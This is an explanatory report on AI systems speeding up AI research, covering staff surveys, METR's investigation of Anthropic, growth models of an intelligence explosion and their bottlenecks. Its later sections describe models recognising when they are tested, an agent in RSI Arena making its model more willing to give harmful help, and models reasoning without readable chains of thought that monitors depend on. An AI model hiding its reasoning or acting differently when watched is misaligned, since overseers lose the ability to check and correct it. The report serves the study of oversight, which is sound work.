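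Economists often use a more flexible model, in which people can make up for limited thinking by writing more code, for example by trying several designs instead of working out which is best. In the simplest version, if code takes an eighth as much effort to write, research output is multiplied by 8^*s*, where *s* is the share of the work that was coding. Output would be 2.8 times as high if coding had been half the work, and 1.5 times as high if it had been a fifth. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagreed. One reader replied that cheap code had let them test more product ideas for less money, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

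Surveys of researchers have not settled how much of the work AI does. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using its best internal model estimated a multiple of around 12 in informal polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

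OpenAI asked 101 research staff a more concrete question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical trade, but it is much lower than the self-reported multiples at Anthropic.

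Faster research should eventually produce faster improvement in models, so their rate of improvement is another check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one. On OpenAI's internal version, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while agent use per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. Much of that growth came too late to show up in this comparison, because research takes time to reach a finished model.

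### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research there. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and research efficiency, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of material it considered too sensitive.

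On 5 November, METR published its judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

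Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People outside the company see only the released models, so they could easily miss a recent acceleration.

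METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that estimate is right, without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

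The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI systems tend to do best. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast, and Naam argues that much of the company's acceleration was catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

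The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that the index had sometimes understated real-world gains. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, gives the doubling as the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project, and notes that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

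The public cannot check which reading is right. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to state its overall conclusions freely and to disclose that they depended on the removed material. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should.

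Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing them, but withholding them leaves the company to decide what the public may know about a danger it is helping to create. Five days after METR's report appeared, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

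METR has some independence from AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though the companies give it free access to their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains. Mowshowitz, who found METR's result unsurprising, notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. The two findings can both be true, because the companies may use AI differently or set different standards for what counts as significant.

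### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

METR's other November analysis used a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. The *pretraining loss* shows how badly a model predicts each next token of a text. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th correct token the probability *pᵢ*, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_N*)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Researchers calculate the loss on text kept out of training, so the model cannot score well by memorising. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, and its logarithm is the loss.

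OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the model that began to produce important new mathematics had about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. The change seems small for such a difference in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

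In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a model and its training, predict a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure compares 2026 with a period when pretraining had barely advanced, so it does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer, and the measure captures neither.

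The curve itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, and losses per token can't be compared before and after the change without a correction. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of held-out text was small.

Even if the acceleration is real, most of it probably does not come from AI improving AI. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. But for its most recent models, it reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI". This help matters more than writing code on request, because pretraining determines much of what a model can do.

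### What nobody outside the companies can measure

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review of the public evidence published by the research organisation RAND in October, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems is important because Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence, but METR's account of AI as mainly an assistant supports the finding for at least one leading company.

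Sarma and colleagues also found that companies do not systematically report the quantities that would show how close they are to full delegation. These include the share of research that AI systems have automated and the amount of compute used for experiments that AI systems direct. The compute figure would reveal a change that counting lines of code misses, since an agent can write a lot of code for other people's experiments without choosing any of its own. The researchers would also want to know how much of each model's improvement came from AI systems' ideas. OpenAI tried to measure this through interviews about the Astra models, but the interviews cover one company and rely on memory.

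The UK government's AI Security Institute described the same division of labour in its *Technical primer* of 30 November. According to the primer, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the direction and judge the results. The institute is uncertain how much further and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down or speed up.

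## How fast the cycles could compound, and what could slow them

AI can speed up AI research without making it keep accelerating. If AI doubled the speed of research once, ten years of progress would take five, and the pace would then stay the same. An intelligence explosion requires the time between improvements to keep shrinking. Whether it does depends on how much research ability each improvement adds and how much harder the next one is to find.

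The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more, until most of its improvement comes from its own work. Bostrom called this point the *crossover*.

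Suppose effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence after the crossover. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by a steady percentage, like compound interest. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and the system gains the same amount every year. The percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls, so a company could pass the crossover and still see no explosion. METR found that AI was helping at Anthropic mainly as an assistant, so the company had probably not passed the crossover by October 2026.

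### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one small project could use such a loop to overtake everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another and which keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He doubted the plan would work, because the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something like it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help a team build better tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically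 more productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's loop was weak because a better mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving what does the research.

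Hanson's argument is also weaker if one company can run its own community of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers a leading developer could run if they were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of people who work at these companies.

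A head start would also matter more if progress were faster. At ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind would be missing progress that now takes two and a half years. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to gain more intelligence. He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1.

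If the equivalent of *k* for AI is below 1, the easy improvements soon run out, and millions of copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than a single copy would. If it is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that is already growing. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this second view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If it is well above 1, an AI reinvests its gains in better software and more hardware and soon far surpasses people.

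To support the explosive case, Yudkowsky argued that human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially more evolution for each step. This is thin evidence about AI research, which works nothing like natural selection. But his question about returns was a good one, and economists have since tried to answer it with data.

### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress in general:

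d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of the AI software, or how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of compute.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* is rising.
- *E* is research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are.
- λ (lambda) measures the benefit of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.
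- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. At β = 0, the same researchers could raise *A* by the same percentage every year. With a higher β, their percentage gains shrink.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Writing *E* = *kA*, where *k* is now just a constant, and putting this into the equation gives

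d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if *r* is exactly 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

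Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of *r* exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ a lot. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, *r* is 2 for Chan and colleagues and 1.3 for Ord.

As a worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, the next takes 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. The time for nine doublings is

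4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. After nine doublings, the software would be 512 times as good. At today's steady pace, those doublings would take about 40 months.

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and are very uncertain. The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals, which the analysis gives a 90% probability of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values at which progress would fade.

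The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate may be this high because compute was growing rapidly in the same years, and gains from compute were counted as gains from research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would make *r* too high.

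Even a correct value of *r* would not be enough to calculate the 17 months, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged but, by the same method, increases the 17 months to about 32.

Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and the harness. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones could.

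### Why the length of a cycle matters

Taken literally, the worked example continues past a tenfold speed-up. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months, at which point *A* would be infinite. Few if any researchers expect this, but Ord asks what would have to be true for growth even to head in that direction.

He describes a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

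2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years the speed would be infinite.

The model depends on a shrinking *generation time*, the time one cycle takes. If every cycle took at least three months, at most four would fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord proves that growth without limit by a fixed date requires generation times to fall towards zero, and to fall quickly enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, whereas cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years. The size of each improvement matters much less, because if cycles shrank fast enough, even adding the same small amount each time would produce unlimited growth by a fixed date.

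The Chicago reaction shows how much a delay can matter. Its *k* was 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them *k* would have been slightly below 1. The reaction therefore doubled only every two minutes, and the physicists could shut it down after 28 minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

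Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of an AI research loop can approach zero. He considers the following course plausible.

1. People do the research, and AI improves at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the work. Generation time falls towards machine speeds, and the percentage rate climbs.
3. Generation time reaches a minimum. Growth continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate.
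4. The systems approach some limit, and progress levels off at a plateau.

Self-improvement might plateau far below the highest possible intelligence, because the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a shortage of training data could stop it. But the phases before the plateau could still be dangerous. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, leaving people a tenth of the usual time to examine each advance.

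Growth figures alone can't show which course a company is on. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord recommends also looking at other evidence, such as how far generation time could fall.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to computer chips has required more and more research effort. There is little reason to think AI research is different.

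The model already allows for this through β, and the outcome depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

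This reply is only as reliable as the estimates of *r*. It also assumes that more researchers can get more done with the same compute.

### Compute for experiments

A million AI researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips to test their ideas. Economists often describe such a situation with the formula

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1−γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *F* is useful research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute, and ρ (rho) shows how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Even unlimited labour then cannot push *F* above γ^(1/ρ) × *K*.

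In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought finds that if ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. The exact figure is 2^5, or 32, if compute and labour have equal weights. This limit is high enough to let a decade of software progress happen in about four months.

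Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable compute is by estimating the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing their experiments better, and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is below 1, compute limits the useful effort, and progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

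Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, which suggests labour can replace compute quite easily.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

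Much therefore depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, and the data are too poor to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They report qualitatively similar results in all their checks, but in one of them, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

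Some evidence favours the pessimistic version. Henry Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts *r* about threefold, to below 1, when compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, because automation multiplies only the labour. The acceleration in the worked example would then become a slowdown.

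However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If so, the AI workforce could do that research and partly remove its own bottleneck.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts may be of little use for training systems that are better than the experts.

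In mathematics and programming, developers have a model attempt a problem, check its answer with a program, and train the model on its successes. Much AI research suits the same method, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

A shortage of data might therefore make the acceleration uneven instead of preventing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become rapidly better at programming, mathematics and algorithm design while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Progress on that work might later speed up, because a narrow system could discover a method that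 lets models learn from much less data.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to ten times, while a hundredth would limit it to 100 times. The pace of research would therefore depend heavily on how quickly that remaining share shrinks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, consider AI that spreads through the economy and speeds up other technologies as well as its own development. In a July 2026 paper, as Chan and colleagues report, they found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth, even if some tasks remain bottlenecks. This shows that explosive growth is possible in a model, but nobody yet has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will hold back the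 rest.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the compute used by that process, the total would fall only by half. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could speed up while AI systems made the improvements available to them, then slow down until they learned to improve something else.

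### Training runs and parallel work

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly AI systems come up with ideas for it. These systems could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method could achieve. Rewriting the harness is quicker still, but the unchanged model limits the gains.

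Long training runs would rule out Solomonoff's ever-shorter cycles, but progress could still be very fast. If each generation took three months and made the software four times as good, it would be 256 times as good after a year. The doubling time of 4.5 months in the worked example gives about a sixfold improvement a year.

Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, and probably repeat this several times. The usual growth models ignore this limit: they allow for extra researchers being less useful than the first ones, but still assume that enough of them could make progress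 arbitrarily fast.

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, adds *parallelization technology* to the model. This is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it side by side and combine the results, such as a good simulator or software for coordinating AI agents. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

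AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which the difficulty of coordination could limit progress again. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would, at least until developers learn to make them more varied.

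How much these limits matter is an open question. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities round the loop:

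(software gain from research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from software) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, making software 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each extra point makes research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points add about 1% to research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient. The original 1% gain therefore leads to another gain of about 1%. If each point adds more than 15%, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates.

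They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, which is 9% per point, compounded, if spread evenly over those 16 points. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true average may be even lower.

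That suggests the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months implies that software efficiency rises about sixfold a year. With this rate instead of a tripling, and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, the same as the estimated effect.

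In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The calculation also holds compute fixed, which is unrealistic over several years. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. Local opposition to data centres works against this loop, and in the first three months of 2026 it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States.

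## Why people might not understand the systems that result

After a year of repeated self-improvement, a company could have a system that scores higher on every test but that its own staff can barely explain. The danger would depend on what the staff didn't know.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose an AI system changes how information passes between the layers of a model, and the new model scores higher on a programming test. Researchers then know that the change works on that test, but they may have no idea why. They also don't know how the new model will behave in situations they haven't tested, such as when a hospital connects it to patient records.

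People can often use something successfully without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They could do so fairly safely because they had learned from long experience what it does in many kinds of patient. People can't build up a record like that for a model that is replaced after three months.

People who can explain why a system works can predict how it will behave in situations they haven't tried. An engineer who knows why a bridge stays up can calculate whether it will hold a heavier lorry without sending one across. Without an explanation or a long record of use, people have to rely on tests, and a change can succeed on one test while doing harm that the test doesn't measure. In RSI Arena, an agent trying to strengthen its model also made it far more willing to give harmful help. The researchers found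 this because they ran a separate safety test.

### What developers can explain today

Developers only partly understand their current models. They know the architecture, the data and the training method in detail, but they can't point to a line of code that makes a model polite or good at chemistry. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, says that researchers already struggle to fully understand what AI systems produce.

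Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, which has its own limits. OpenAI wants to know whether its models will behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to a statement quoted in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without failing, researchers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After passing 10,000 tests, the model could still fail three times in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million requests a day. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use.

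*Interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model by examining its internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that appear when the model is dealing with a particular idea. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes.

Anthropic had some success with interpretability when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the model's behavior, and a judge scored how far the internal readings showed the model treating the situation as a test. A score of six or more out of ten meant that the readings tied this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The tools are useful because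 a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and someone who read only the transcript would miss it.

However, the readings left open how test awareness affected the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Investigators also have to know what to look for. They could check Mythos 5.2 for test awareness because researchers had already thought of it, but a heavily redesigned successor might rely on ideas nobody had thought to search for.

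### More changes than people can review

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck. If the same reviewers had to read all of it in the same hours, they could spend only an eighth as much time on each line. The company can slow down, accept weaker review, or give some of the reviewing to AI.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because all of these bugs had got past the checks used at the time. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and the test covered only bugs that had already caused visible trouble.

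An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop about using AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Each environment rewards certain behavior, so a flaw in one could teach a model behavior that nobody intended. Toner and colleagues expect that as automation increases, researchers will have fewer results in a form people can follow and less time to review them, because competition pushes companies to move fast.

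In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that those systems miss may affect later generations of models (Inc. Russia, 2026). Under full delegation, the backlog of unchecked work would have no natural limit, because each generation could start work before anyone had reviewed the previous one.

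### Designs that come without a theory

A search that tries many variants and keeps the ones that do well can find a better design without revealing why it is better. People could still follow the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes because they were ordinary software features. But a search through possible architectures might find an odd arrangement of connections that happened to beat thousands of others. Engineers could read every line of the code that defines it and still not know why it performed better.

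Researchers who don't know why a design works can't tell whether it will keep its advantage when conditions change, because the advantage may depend on the size of the model, the training data or a quirk of the test. They can remove the changes one at a time and measure the effect of each, which takes 20 experiments for 20 changes. But changes can also affect one another, and 20 changes can be combined in more than a million ways. People already keep designs they can't explain. Automated search would worsen this problem, and a fast self-improvement loop would add new unexplained changes to old ones.

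### Researchers out of practice

Chan and colleagues warn that as people become less involved in AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. They report that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Some staff already feel detached from their projects. One Anthropic employee said in May that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks don't measure skill, and the first employee may still be an excellent code reviewer. There is little direct evidence that AI researchers are losing expertise.

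People could also lose the ability to understand these systems more gradually. Anthropic says its staff usually begin with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button, then learn to design their own approach to a problem, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. AI agents are now very good at the beginner's tasks. If newcomers no longer do them, companies may later run short of people with the judgment that today's senior researchers developed by starting with such tasks. A company that wanted to take back research it had delegated to AI would need those people immediately.

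### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This has given developers an unusually convenient way to see what a model is planning, although it isn't a complete or reliable record of what the model computes.

Models write out their reasoning partly because of their architecture. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. It handles a long calculation by writing down intermediate results and using them as input. An architecture that carried its internal numbers directly from one step to the next would have less need for written reasoning. An AI system told to improve its own design might adopt such an architecture because it made reasoning more efficient, without intending to hide anything.

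*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and others at OpenAI, reports that some architectural changes and better pretraining make models better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

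AISI researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best model tested earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

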